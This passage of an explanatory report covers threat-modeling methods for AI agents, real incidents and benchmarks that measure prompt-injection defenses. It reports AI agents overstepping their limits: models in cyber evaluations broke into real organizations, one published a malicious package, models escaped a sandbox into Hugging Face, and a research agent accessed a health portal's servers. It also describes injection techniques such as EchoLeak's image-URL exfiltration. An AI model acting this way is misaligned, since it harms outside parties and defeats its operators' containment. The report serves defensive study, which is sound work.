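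Version 2.0 followed in June 2026. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) lists seven additions:

- compromised plug-ins, tool descriptions or prompt templates that change an agent's behavior through ordinary language instead of malicious code
- instructions that look like part of the task but redirect the agent's goal
- an agent that gains privileges by claiming a false role to another agent
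- instructions hidden in images or screens, for agents that operate a computer visually
- material introduced early in a session that biases later steps, although no single step looks suspicious
- abuse of the protocols that connect agents to tools
- agents revealing how they work, which helps an attacker plan.

At least two of these would improve the email assistant's threat model. The assistant might tell a correspondent which tools it has and when it asks the user for approval. Plain STRIDE covers this as information disclosure, but a team thinking about private files might not consider the assistant's own design a secret. It is harder to find a threat that gradually biases a session with STRIDE, because each flow looks acceptable and the threat is in the sequence.

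Microsoft's list is the only one of these whose makers say they checked it against a sustained program of attacks. Red teamers attacked deployed agents over twelve months. Their findings confirmed some of the first version's predictions, contradicted others and exposed failures that nobody had anticipated. Microsoft was right to revise the list afterwards.

The test provides limited evidence, however. Microsoft's announcement describes some failures as occurring at "high" or "very high" frequency but doesn't include how many systems the team attacked, how often each attack worked or which predictions were wrong. The team had also written the list of failures it was looking for, and red teamers tend to find what they look for. The exercise supports the claim that these failures occur in deployed agents, but it doesn't show whether developers who used the first version built agents with fewer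 of them.

### MAESTRO's layers

MAESTRO divides an agent system into layers and lists threats for each. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, presented the original version, which has seven:

| Layer | Contents | A possible threat to the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Users, business applications and other agents | Someone passes off a malicious agent as the assistant |
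| 6. Security and compliance | Controls across all layers, including AI security tools | An attacker trains the AI email filter to accept malicious messages |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Testing and monitoring | Private emails leak through the activity logs |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers and cloud services | A break-in at the hosting company exposes every user's assistant |
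| 3. Agent frameworks | Software for building agents | A library contains malicious code |
| 2. Data operations | Databases and document retrieval | Someone plants a false document in the files |
| 1. Foundation models | The language model | A hidden trigger makes the model misbehave |

A team using MAESTRO divides its system into these layers and looks for threats within each layer, then for threats that cross between layers. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure and plants false data in the agent's data store, which corrupts the model's next update. The team then ranks the threats by likelihood and impact, plans mitigations, and carries them out while monitoring for new threats.

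MAESTRO's layers would have helped the team notice that the email assistant's diagram left out outside software libraries and the activity logs, which contain copies of private emails. STRIDE could have analyzed both if the team had drawn them. Here MAESTRO doesn't add a new kind of threat, but it helps teams better answer "What are we working on?" by listing what an agent system usually contains.

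Some of Huang's criticism of STRIDE is overstated for the same reason. For example, he writes that STRIDE lacks the scope to address data poisoning, but changing the data a model learns from is tampering with a data store. STRIDE does lack an explanation of why someone would do this or what it would achieve. The criticism is stronger for agents that act unpredictably or influence one another, because their behavior doesn't belong to any single element of a diagram.

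Surprisingly, MAESTRO doesn't name prompt injection among the roughly 50 threats it lists for its seven layers. The closest entries concern manipulated goals, misused tools and corrupted document retrieval. Huang mentions it only later, in a set of common agent designs, where the attacker is talking to a chatbot directly. A team could work through every layer without considering a malicious email, the greatest danger to this assistant. The length of the list is also a concern, since the students in Scandariato and colleagues' experiment overlooked most of the threats in a long catalog.

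Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), which the industry group released for open review in June, may fix some of this. It expands the seven layers to ten. A companion paper, Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), groups them into three domains. Layers 1 to 3 cover infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge, layers 4 to 7 cover what the agent does and where, and layers 8 to 10 cover governance and accountability. The companion paper also connects the architecture to OWASP's top 10, so a team using both should be less likely to miss hijacked goals.

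### New meanings for STRIDE's letters

Two other groups kept STRIDE but changed its categories. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a category, A, for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection, poisoned context, subverted reasoning and unsafe tool use. For the email assistant, this category would have prompted the team to finish the last row of its table.

The new A category is convenient, but it overlaps with the other six because it describes how something goes wrong rather than what goes wrong. If a malicious email causes the assistant to leak a file, the method falls under A and the result under "information disclosure." As with the overlaps in the original STRIDE, this matters mainly when someone counts the threats.

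ASTRIDE also automates the analysis. Three AI models that can interpret images each examine a diagram and list threats. A fourth model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, then combines their lists into one threat model. This could save time, but the analysis will miss whatever the diagram leaves out.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, instead give each of the six letters a new meaning for AI systems in general. (An unrelated method from 2021 has the same name.)

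| Original type | STRIDE-AI's version |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Impersonating a trusted model |
| Tampering | Poisoning the model or its training data |
| Repudiation | Losing track of where an output came from |
| Information disclosure | Recovering private training data by questioning the model |
| Denial of service | Exhausting the system with expensive requests |
| Elevation of privilege | Getting around the model's safety rules |

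These threats are real, but most concern the model more than what an agent does with it. An email assistant is more likely to disclose information by sending someone a file than by revealing its training data. A team modeling threats to this assistant should use both the old meanings and the new ones, because replacing the old ones would make its threat model worse.

The more useful idea for agents is a "probabilistic trust boundary," which the team marks on the diagram when it traces data from its source to the model. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz say little about where to put one. A sensible interpretation is that it marks places where software passes data to a model whose response nobody can predict with certainty. The email assistant would then have one around its language model, where the original diagram had no boundary.

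### What the evaluations measured

The evidence for ASTRIDE is weaker than its description as "accurate" suggests. Bandara and colleagues generated about 1,200 synthetic diagrams with labeled threats and trained their image models on two thirds of them. They reported how errors fell during training and showed examples of the models' output. In one, a model listed only prompt injection before training, and afterwards also listed poisoned context and unsafe tool use. Errors were consistently higher on diagrams the models hadn't trained on, which Bandara and colleagues acknowledge may mean the models had partly memorized the training examples.

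The researchers set aside about 200 records, a sixth of the total, for testing. That would have been enough to calculate precision and recall, but they report neither. Even good scores might only have meant that the models had learned patterns particular to the program that generated the records.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz report a measured improvement for a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. They wrote 50 malicious prompts, ten in each of five categories, and tried each one three times. Their threat analysis had identified the emails as a serious danger, so they removed formatting from retrieved documents and marked the emails as separate from the chatbot's instructions. The attack success rate fell from 80% to 15%.

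This shows that someone following the method can find a serious problem and reduce it, but not that the method was necessary. Any analyst who knew about prompt injection would probably have worried about the emails, and the method wasn't compared with plain STRIDE. The cause of the drop is also unclear. The success rate of direct attempts to break the chatbot's rules, which don't depend on retrieved emails, fell from 70% to 10%, although the two changes mainly concerned retrieved text. In addition, an attack counted as successful even if the chatbot only wrote something it shouldn't have. For an agent with tools, it matters more whether it takes a harmful action.

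Huang's original article on MAESTRO reports no evaluation, and later work has mostly demonstrated how to apply it. *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* (Huang and Habler, 2025) uses it to analyze a system that lets agents communicate. Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, went further and attacked an agent they had built to monitor a computer network. They replayed old network traffic to overload the agent and, separately, altered the log file that served as its memory. Both attacks delayed the agent's updates and increased its workload.

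Zambare and colleagues consider older methods inadequate for agents and present the results as support for MAESTRO. But plain STRIDE has a category for each attack, since overloading a system is denial of service and altering a log file is tampering. The experiment confirms that the threats were real, but it does not show that a team needed MAESTRO to find them.

None of these publications reports that a team using one of the methods shipped an agent with fewer vulnerabilities. The methods are new and such a study would take time, so the lack of such results isn't evidence that they fail. Many companies may not be using them yet. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, call MAESTRO an excellent "conceptual map" but observe that developers are deploying agents without corresponding threat models.

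### Whether plain STRIDE is enough

A defender of plain STRIDE could argue that the method was sound but the team's diagram was wrong. The diagram should have shown the assistant as two processes, the language model and the ordinary code that carries out its requests, with a trust boundary between them. The team would then assume that the model could output any request, as if a stranger had chosen it.

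The new diagram has 16 elements and 51 combinations, 12 more than before. The most important new element is the flow of requests from the model to the code. Because this flow now crosses a trust boundary, a team using STRIDE must ask what happens if a request is malicious. The team can then use familiar security measures. The code can refuse to open files that the user couldn't open, require approval before sending a file outside the company, and keep notes from emails separate from the user's instructions.

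This approach deals with most of what the first diagram left out. The team no longer has to predict the model's path, because every path to a harmful action ends in a request that the code can check. The confidential price list stays inside the company unless the user approves sending it, whether the request came from a malicious email, a poisoned memory or the model's own bad judgment.

*Taking Maestro in Stride*, an article by the security firm Bishop Fox, argues that STRIDE fails for agents because an agent is a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at the same time, and may be trusted in one role and dangerous in another. This problem is less serious than it sounds, since a team can draw one agent as several elements. The article recommends using STRIDE and MAESTRO together. It also recommends treating agents like potential insider threats, which is nearly the same as putting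 the model outside the trust boundary.

The defense of STRIDE does depend on the team knowing where to draw that boundary. The team can't learn this from the original six categories, and Microsoft's older tool, with its fixed library of threats, missed all ten AI flaws in Adamov and colleagues' practice bank. But a sentence or two may be enough to teach it, such as "assume the model may follow instructions in anything it reads." In Braz and colleagues' code review experiment, a short reminder produced most of the improvement and the checklists added little. If the same is true here, a team might gain almost as much from that sentence as from a catalog of 50 threats.

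Ordinary code can check a request against a rule, but it often can't tell whether the user wants it. If the user regularly sends contracts to outside lawyers, a malicious request to send one to someone posing as a lawyer may look normal. The code can ask the user to approve the request, but people who see many approval prompts stop reading them carefully. Microsoft's red teamers got past human approval more consistently than any other defense, partly by exploiting this fatigue. Microsoft now advises developers to generate the approval message from the action instead of the agent's description of it, so that a deceived agent can't describe a leak as a routine reply. A team using STRIDE might think of that measure, but it is much more likely to do so with a list that names overwhelmed reviewers as a threat.

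The assistant's answers are even harder to control. If it gives the user an attacker's bank details, it hasn't opened a forbidden file or sent a message, so the code has no request to refuse. The assistant could display the supplier's original invoice beside its answer, but this protects only users who compare the two.

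## Whether agent threat models would have caught recent incidents

Real incidents are a harder test of these methods than an invented email assistant. For each incident, we can ask whether a published method had a category for the threat, whether a team using that category would have found the specific failure, and whether the operator had considered the threat beforehand. The answers often differ, because a threat can be on a list without anyone checking the part of the system where it occurs.

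### A malicious email and a malicious tool

In June 2025, researchers at the startup Aim Security published EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and company files. The attacker sends the user an email containing instructions to put private information into the web address of an image. When the user later asks Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieves the email along with other documents and follows the instructions. The information reaches the attacker when the user's software tries to load the image, so the user doesn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

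The email assistant's threat model in the last section includes this kind of attack, and STRIDE covers the result as information disclosure. Microsoft knew about the general threat, since it had built defenses against malicious instructions in documents. But a team that checked every request to open a file or send a message could still have missed EchoLeak, because Copilot only wrote an answer and the user's software fetched the image. The team would have needed another arrow on its diagram, from the user's screen to the internet, to find the flaw.

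In September 2025, the security firm Koi reported a malicious tool called postmark-mcp, which let agents send messages through the email service Postmark. More than a dozen versions were harmless before an update added a line of code that secretly copied every outgoing email to an outside address.

Here the published categories would have helped more. An entry such as "compromised suppliers" prompts a team fairly directly to ask who can change a tool after the company has approved it. The team could then have kept the version it had and read each update before installing it. But a team that threat modeled its agent only once, when it adopted the tool, and examined only the tool's code at that time would have found nothing wrong.

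OWASP finished its top 10 for agents in December 2025, after both cases, and drew on real incidents to write it. Both cases fit the list, but this is weak evidence that it can predict new ones. Incidents from 2026 are a fairer test because they happened after the list was finished.

### Claude's tests on the open internet

Anthropic tests how well its Claude models can hack by having them break into a fictional company's computer to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that models had broken into three real organizations during these tests. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth incident, from January.

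| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The fictional company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, the model attacked the real company, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The model published a malicious package in PyPI. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. |
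| Internal research model | Unable to reach its target, the model scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realized the company was real. |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. |

All four prompts told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises in the first three incidents, knew about the open connection.

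The OWASP top 10 was available by then, but its entries fit these incidents poorly. A "rogue agent" pursues something other than its purpose, but Anthropic found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the assigned exercise. Goal hijacking doesn't fit either, because nobody had hijacked the models' goals. The misaligned behavior in OWASP's longer guide fits better because it can arise without an attacker. But a team that listed "the model may behave in a misaligned way" as a threat would still not have known that the network was open.

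STRIDE would have had a different problem. A team using it considers what could go wrong with each element of its data flow diagram. If the team wrongly believes a test is sealed off, it draws no arrow to the internet, so its list omits the threats from that connection and nothing shows they are missing. The most useful step would have been to check the diagram against the real system, for example by trying to open a public website from the test machine. Anthropic says that carefully validating every route to the internet would have helped expose the problem sooner.

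Anthropic's published accounts also suggest why nobody had made this a priority. A test containing only fictional companies can seem low-risk because it holds nothing real to steal or damage. In April, months before it discovered any of the incidents, Anthropic started a large effort to strengthen its security and temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company's work on containment and monitoring had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all." For these tests, it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment.

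The prompts passed the false belief on to the models. "You do not have internet access" describes the system but gives a model no instruction if that description is false. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead, and to state which targets are in scope.

The benefit of better prompts is uncertain. When researchers reran parts of Opus 4.7's transcripts with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Clearer evidence that the environment was real had little effect on Mythos 5's actions until that evidence became unambiguous. A team could therefore have identified the right threat and still chosen a mitigation that worked for only one of the two models.

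Mythos 5 got credentials from one victim's malware scanner, which installs packages to check whether they are malicious. Anthropic believes the scanner nevertheless treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. The scanner's owner could have found this assumption with plain STRIDE, since every package crosses a trust boundary when it enters the scanner.

### The escape into Hugging Face

OpenAI's test environment was also supposed to be isolated, but in July 2026 the company disclosed that several of its models had used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape it during a cybersecurity test. The models then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

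OpenAI had evidently considered containment. DW quotes the company's description of the test as a "tightly controlled digital testing ground" with limited internet access, and ORX, an association that collects data on operational risk, notes that OpenAI intended the isolation as a safeguard. The threat also clearly fits STRIDE as elevation of privilege by a process inside the boundary. A team could have asked what the models would be able to reach if the isolation failed, even though it could not have listed a vulnerability that nobody knew about.

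OpenAI's broader lesson about threat models, in a report quoted by CyberScoop, is that organizations should stop assuming sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction. OpenAI adds that agents can combine weaknesses into attack paths that people may miss when they assess each weakness separately. This problem isn't new, but it matters more when an agent can spend days trying combinations.

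### The Medicare portal

The third case from 2026 arose during a research task, not a hacking exercise. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance program, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

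Whether this counts as hacking is disputed. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reports that the portal's archived code directed visitors to an address that required no login. If so, the agent may simply have gone where the site sent it. But OpenAI told the agency in charge by email that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, had read parts of internal program files, and had created a small test file. The agency's security team later confirmed that a vulnerability existed. Both accounts could be true, since the portal may have led the agent to an unprotected address where it did things no ordinary visitor would do. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

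For the portal, this was a conventional threat. A public page that lets strangers run instructions on the server is elevation of privilege, and a team using STRIDE in 1999 would have had a good chance of listing it. The flaw was the same whether the stranger was a person or an agent.

OpenAI's side is less conventional. "Tool misuse" roughly fits, but it would probably have led a team to ask how an outsider could turn the agent against OpenAI or its users. Here the agent harmed an outsider while working on an ordinary request. A team that had listed this threat might also have planned whom to notify and how quickly. OpenAI had documented the incident internally by August 12 and emailed the agency on September 10. The email went to an inbox for public tips, where staff first saw it a day and a half later.

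### Missing categories and false assumptions

In most of these cases, a suitable category existed but somebody had relied on an assumption that turned out to be false.

| Case | Did a published category fit? | Would it have pointed to the failure? | Had the operator considered the threat? | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Yes | Only with a more complete diagram | Yes, in general terms | Writing an answer can't send data out |
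| Malicious email tool | Yes | Yes | Unknown; many operators | An approved tool stays the same |
| Claude's tests | Loosely | No | Not adequately for outside partners' tests | The test has no internet connection |
| Hugging Face | Yes | To an escape, but not to the unknown flaw | Yes | The isolation will hold |
| Medicare portal | Loosely | Probably not on OpenAI's side | Unknown | A research task is harmless to strangers |

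Some of the assumptions in the last column are inferences from what happened, because the operators haven't published the threat models they had at the time. The distinction between a missing category and a false assumption still matters because they need different remedies. Someone can add a missing category to the list, but a longer list won't help if everyone wrongly believes a network is closed.

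Harm to outsiders is the closest thing to a missing category in STRIDE. The method was designed to protect the system on the diagram, but an agent can also endanger systems that aren't on it. Only spoofing and repudiation apply to external entities. If Anthropic's testers had drawn the internet as an external entity with one flow in each direction, they would have had eight more combinations to consider, two for the entity and three for each flow. None of the eight describes the agent breaking into someone else's computer. Spoofing comes closest, since it might have led someone to ask how the model would tell the fictional company from a real one with the same name.

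In several cases, the agent also couldn't complete its task in the intended way. Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, and the research model couldn't reach its target at all. The Medicare agent had failed to get data elsewhere. CyberScoop reports that the earliest activity OpenAI connected with the Hugging Face breach was in May, when a model without internet access received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files. It would therefore be useful to ask what any agent will do if its task is impossible.

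Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no intended solution within its scope and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. Once it knew to look for this, it built a simulated version, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The simulation may not predict real behavior well, but it shows that a team can do much more with a specific threat than with an entry such as "misaligned behavior."

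Ross McKerchar of the security firm Sophos argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that the Hugging Face breach was mainly a failure of containment, which long-established security fundamentals already address, and draws the same lesson from Anthropic's disclosure. The argument is convincing for the open connection, and Anthropic agrees that its incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. It is less helpful for the Medicare agent, because that agent's research task may have required internet access, and isolation can't protect outsiders from an agent that needs to visit their websites.

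### The hindsight problem

All of these failures look predictable in hindsight, partly because broad categories fit almost any failure. ORX files the Hugging Face breach under three causes, including "inadequate testing/development." That label is reasonable for a database of past losses, but it would fit most software failures, so OpenAI couldn't have used it to decide what to test.

The category that an incident fits can also change after the event. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that the models had acted recklessly and that their reasoning was biased toward believing they were in a simulation. The first explanation fits MAESTRO's infrastructure layer, and the second fits OWASP's category of misaligned behavior. Someone defending either method could claim a success by choosing the explanation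 that fits it.

Warnings from before an incident are better evidence that people could have foreseen it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and leaving their test environments. One was an alert from a monitoring tool on June 27. Anthropic had also described milder versions of biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier reports on its models. Both companies could recognize these threats without a new category.

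Even so, such warnings are easy to overrate, because we hear about the alerts that preceded a breach but not about how many similar alerts had no breach after them. The pattern of impossible tasks is easy to overrate too, because agents probably often fail at tasks without attacking anyone.

The threats were also rare enough that a careful team could have ranked them low if it judged likelihood by a single exercise. Anthropic's first review found 6 harmful runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. When agents run many thousands of times, a team should estimate how often a threat will occur across all the runs.

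A collection of incidents can't show how often threat modeling succeeds, either, because if a team foresaw an attack and prevented it, there was no incident to report. The 2022 study of open-source packages left out successes in the same way.

A fairer test would put reviewers in the position of the original team. Researchers could collect the designs of 20 agent systems as they stood before a certain date, ten that later had an incident and ten that didn't. Reviewers who weren't told the outcomes would list and rank threats, some using plain STRIDE and others using one of the newer methods. The reviewers would have to be people unfamiliar with the cases, or AI models trained before the incidents became public, since a newer model's training data might include accounts of what went wrong. A method would get credit only if the specific failure was near the top of a reviewer's list, where a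 busy team would have dealt with it. The ten systems without incidents would show whether the method produces the same warnings for every agent.

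## How to measure whether an agent's defenses work

The developer of an AI agent can measure how often a defense works by running the same attack hundreds of times with the defense on and hundreds of times with it off. Past incidents can't provide this rate. Developers need to repeat the attack because an agent may obey a malicious email on one run and ignore it on the next. Repeating an attack would reveal little about most conventional software, where an attack on a particular flaw usually works every time or never.

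The experiment also avoids the main problem with vulnerability counts, which is that they depend on how hard people search. The tester decides how many attacks to run and can use the same ones in both conditions. The closest equivalent among Microsoft's figures was Dan Kaminsky's fuzz testing of several versions of Office.

### Attack success and task success

Besides the attack success rate, a tester needs the task success rate, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes correctly. Here are some fictional results for the mug shop's refund agent:

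| Defense | Attack success | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 85% |
| A filter for suspicious emails | 16% | 84% |
| A filter that blocks every email mentioning money | 2% | 30% |
| Switching the agent off | 0% | 0% |

If attack success were the only measure, switching the agent off would be the best defense, even though the agent would then help no customers. The strict filter is nearly as bad, because it blocks messages that mention money, and customers who want a refund usually mention it.

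Task success during an attack is also worth measuring. An agent that stops working when it notices a malicious email protects the shop's money but leaves the other customers waiting, so the attacker has still caused a denial of service.

Neither rate measures the size of the loss. Suppose 100 attackers each try to get a fraudulent refund of $200. With no defense, 20 succeed and the shop loses $4,000. With the first filter, 16 succeed and it loses $3,200. With a refund cap of $20 and no filter, 20 still get a refund, but the shop loses $400. A test that counted any fraudulent refund as a successful attack would rank the filter above the cap.

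### How a benchmark works

The best-known test of this kind is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), which began with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how it works and reports that it now has over 900 combinations of task and attack. The agent is given an ordinary task in a simulated office, bank, travel service or team chat, such as summarizing unread emails and forwarding the summary to a team leader. The benchmark places malicious text where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as in the body of an email. The text is meant to make the agent do something else, such as send the user's calendar to an outside server.

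After the agent finishes, ordinary code checks what happened in the simulation, for example whether the agent sent the email or transferred the money. This is stricter than the test of STRIDE-AI, which counted an attack as successful if the chatbot merely wrote something it shouldn't have. It also doesn't rely on another language model's judgment.

AgentDojo can also give the agent the attacker's goal as if it were the user's own request, to test whether the agent is able to carry it out. Without this check, an agent that doesn't leak a calendar only because it can't export one would look secure.

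Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged that their attacks and defenses were relatively simple. Newer benchmarks also make the legitimate tasks harder. AgentDyn (2026), for example, has longer tasks and includes some helpful instructions from third parties. A defense that ignores every instruction in an email may stop all the attacks, but it will fail a user who asks the agent to follow the setup steps in a colleague's message. *StepGuard* (2026), which tests a guard model that checks each action before the agent carries it out, reports both attack success and task success on AgentDojo and AgentDyn.

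### Public competitions

Public competitions can supply attacks for benchmarks. In the AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge of March and April 2025, members of the public tried to make anonymous agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports results for 22 models from eight developers. Participants submitted about 1.8 million attacks, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

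That is a success rate of about 3%, but it is hard to interpret. Participants refine their attempts, so many of the failures were probably drafts of attacks that later worked. Participants could also attack by talking to the agent directly, which an outsider who can only send it email can't do.

Gray Swan, the company that hosted the challenge, now runs a recurring competition on indirect prompt injection, in which malicious text reaches the agent through a file, web page or tool. Its partners include the UK AI Security Institute and the large AI developers. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI developer Reflection, Gray Swan held it in late 2025 and repeatedly in 2026. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week bug bounty against agent products in use, which it calls the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind so far.

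Gray Swan turns the winning entries into benchmarks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 2,679 attacks aimed at 41 harmful behaviors. The researchers took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and behavior. Every attack in the benchmark has therefore worked on at least one model, so the benchmark is a much harder test than a random sample of attempts. But it is hardest for the models originally attacked, because the attackers tailored their attacks to those models.

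### What the developers report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of the current Fable 5.2, gives results from a later Gray Swan benchmark. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models. To reduce the problem of tailored attacks, Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitions had not targeted. The percentages are the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in the given number of attempts:

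| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models with Anthropic's general safety filters but without the ones aimed at prompt injection, while the other models may have had extra safeguards.

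Even a 0.1% attack success rate can be too high because, as Anthropic points out, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If each copy had an independent 0.1% chance of working, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would succeed (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

The other large developers publish less than Anthropic. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared the companies' safety documents in June 2026. Anthropic reported results for four settings (tool use, coding, computer use and browsing), with repeated attempts in most of them. OpenAI gave a single score, based on known attacks, for GPT-5.5's connectors, which link the model to outside services. Google had published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models, so the figure for Gemini 3.7 Flash comes from a competitor's document.

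TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a low failure rate when the attack is in the chat and a higher one when it arrives through tools and outside content. The higher rate is the relevant one for the refund agent.

A model's results in one setting may be a poor guide to its results in another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when it operated a computer through its screen. The ranking of models can also change between settings. In Anthropic's September tests with an older attack tool, Claude Sonnet 5 had a lower attack success rate than Opus 5 at coding (0.3% versus 2.7%) but a higher one at computer use (2.3% versus 0.2%). *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) studies this problem with 13 models from six providers on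 all four parts of AgentDojo.

### Attackers who adapt

Testing against a fixed set of attacks overstates how well a defense works, because its designers can keep adjusting it until those attacks fail. A real attacker sees the finished defense and looks for an attack it doesn't stop. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses with attacks adapted to each one. For most of the defenses, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. The adapted attacks got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

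The original experiments correctly measured how well the defenses stopped a particular list of attacks, but readers wanted to know how well the defenses would stop an attacker, who isn't limited to that list.

Anthropic cites this work as a reason not to rely on fixed tests. Its coding evaluation uses Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains to improve with practice. Gray Swan recently built a stronger version, and Anthropic's September card reports results for both versions on the same 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The table shows results for the models with extended reasoning turned on, with and without "probes," filters that check what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

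| Model | Older attacker | Older, with probes | Newer attacker | Newer, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 2.1% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 2.4% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 0.4% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 34 times as often with the newer attacker as with the older one, although the scenarios were the same. Opus 5 looked considerably safer than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but considerably less safe against the newer one. The probes cut the attack success rate against Sonnet 5 by about 70% with the older attacker, but by only 19% with the newer one.

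Smaller updates have a similar effect. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Opus 5's original Gray Swan result, 2.0% after 15 attempts. By September, the same model's figure was 4.8%, probably because the benchmark had gained new attacks and scenarios. A success rate therefore needs a date and a description of the attacker.

Adaptive tests can also be too pessimistic. Gray Swan trained both versions of Shade on the same 40 scenarios it then used for the evaluation. Anthropic calls the stronger version a "highly permissive threat model," since real attackers don't usually know exactly how their target is set up, and repeated attempts make them easier to notice. That argument is reasonable for an agent inside a company but applies less well to a widely sold product, because an attacker can buy a copy and practice on it unnoticed.

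When Anthropic's cybersecurity filter flags a request to Fable 5.1 as risky, it passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Every successful attack in the newer coding test came through a request that Opus 4.8 answered. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter did not split the requests at random, so Fable 5.1 might have done worse on the ones Opus 4.8 answered. The filter seems to have protected against one danger while making another worse, and a developer can discover such an effect only by testing the whole system.

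### How many attempts a comparison needs

Suppose the mug shop wants to know whether its first filter really lowers attack success from 20% to 16%. With 100 attempts in each condition, chance alone could easily produce a gap of four successes. The usual formula for the number of attempts needed in each condition is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a useless filter would appear to make a difference only 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting a real effect of this size. For the shop's filter:

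n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1344) / 0.0016 ≈ 1,443

The shop needs about 1,443 independent attempts without the filter and another 1,443 with it. Larger effects take far fewer attempts to detect, such as 196 per condition for a drop from 20% to 10%.

Anthropic's results for its Chrome browser agent show how much this matters. Anthropic tested several models with no safeguards, old safeguards and improved ones, using about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts for each result:

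| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

By the same formula, detecting the improved safeguards' effect on Opus 4.5 takes about 160 attempts per condition, and detecting the old safeguards' effect on Sonnet 4 takes about 1,750. Anthropic had enough attempts for both, and the first result is very reliable. But detecting the old safeguards' apparent effect on Opus 4.5, a drop of 0.4 percentage points, would take about 70,000 attempts per condition, so they may have done nothing for that model.

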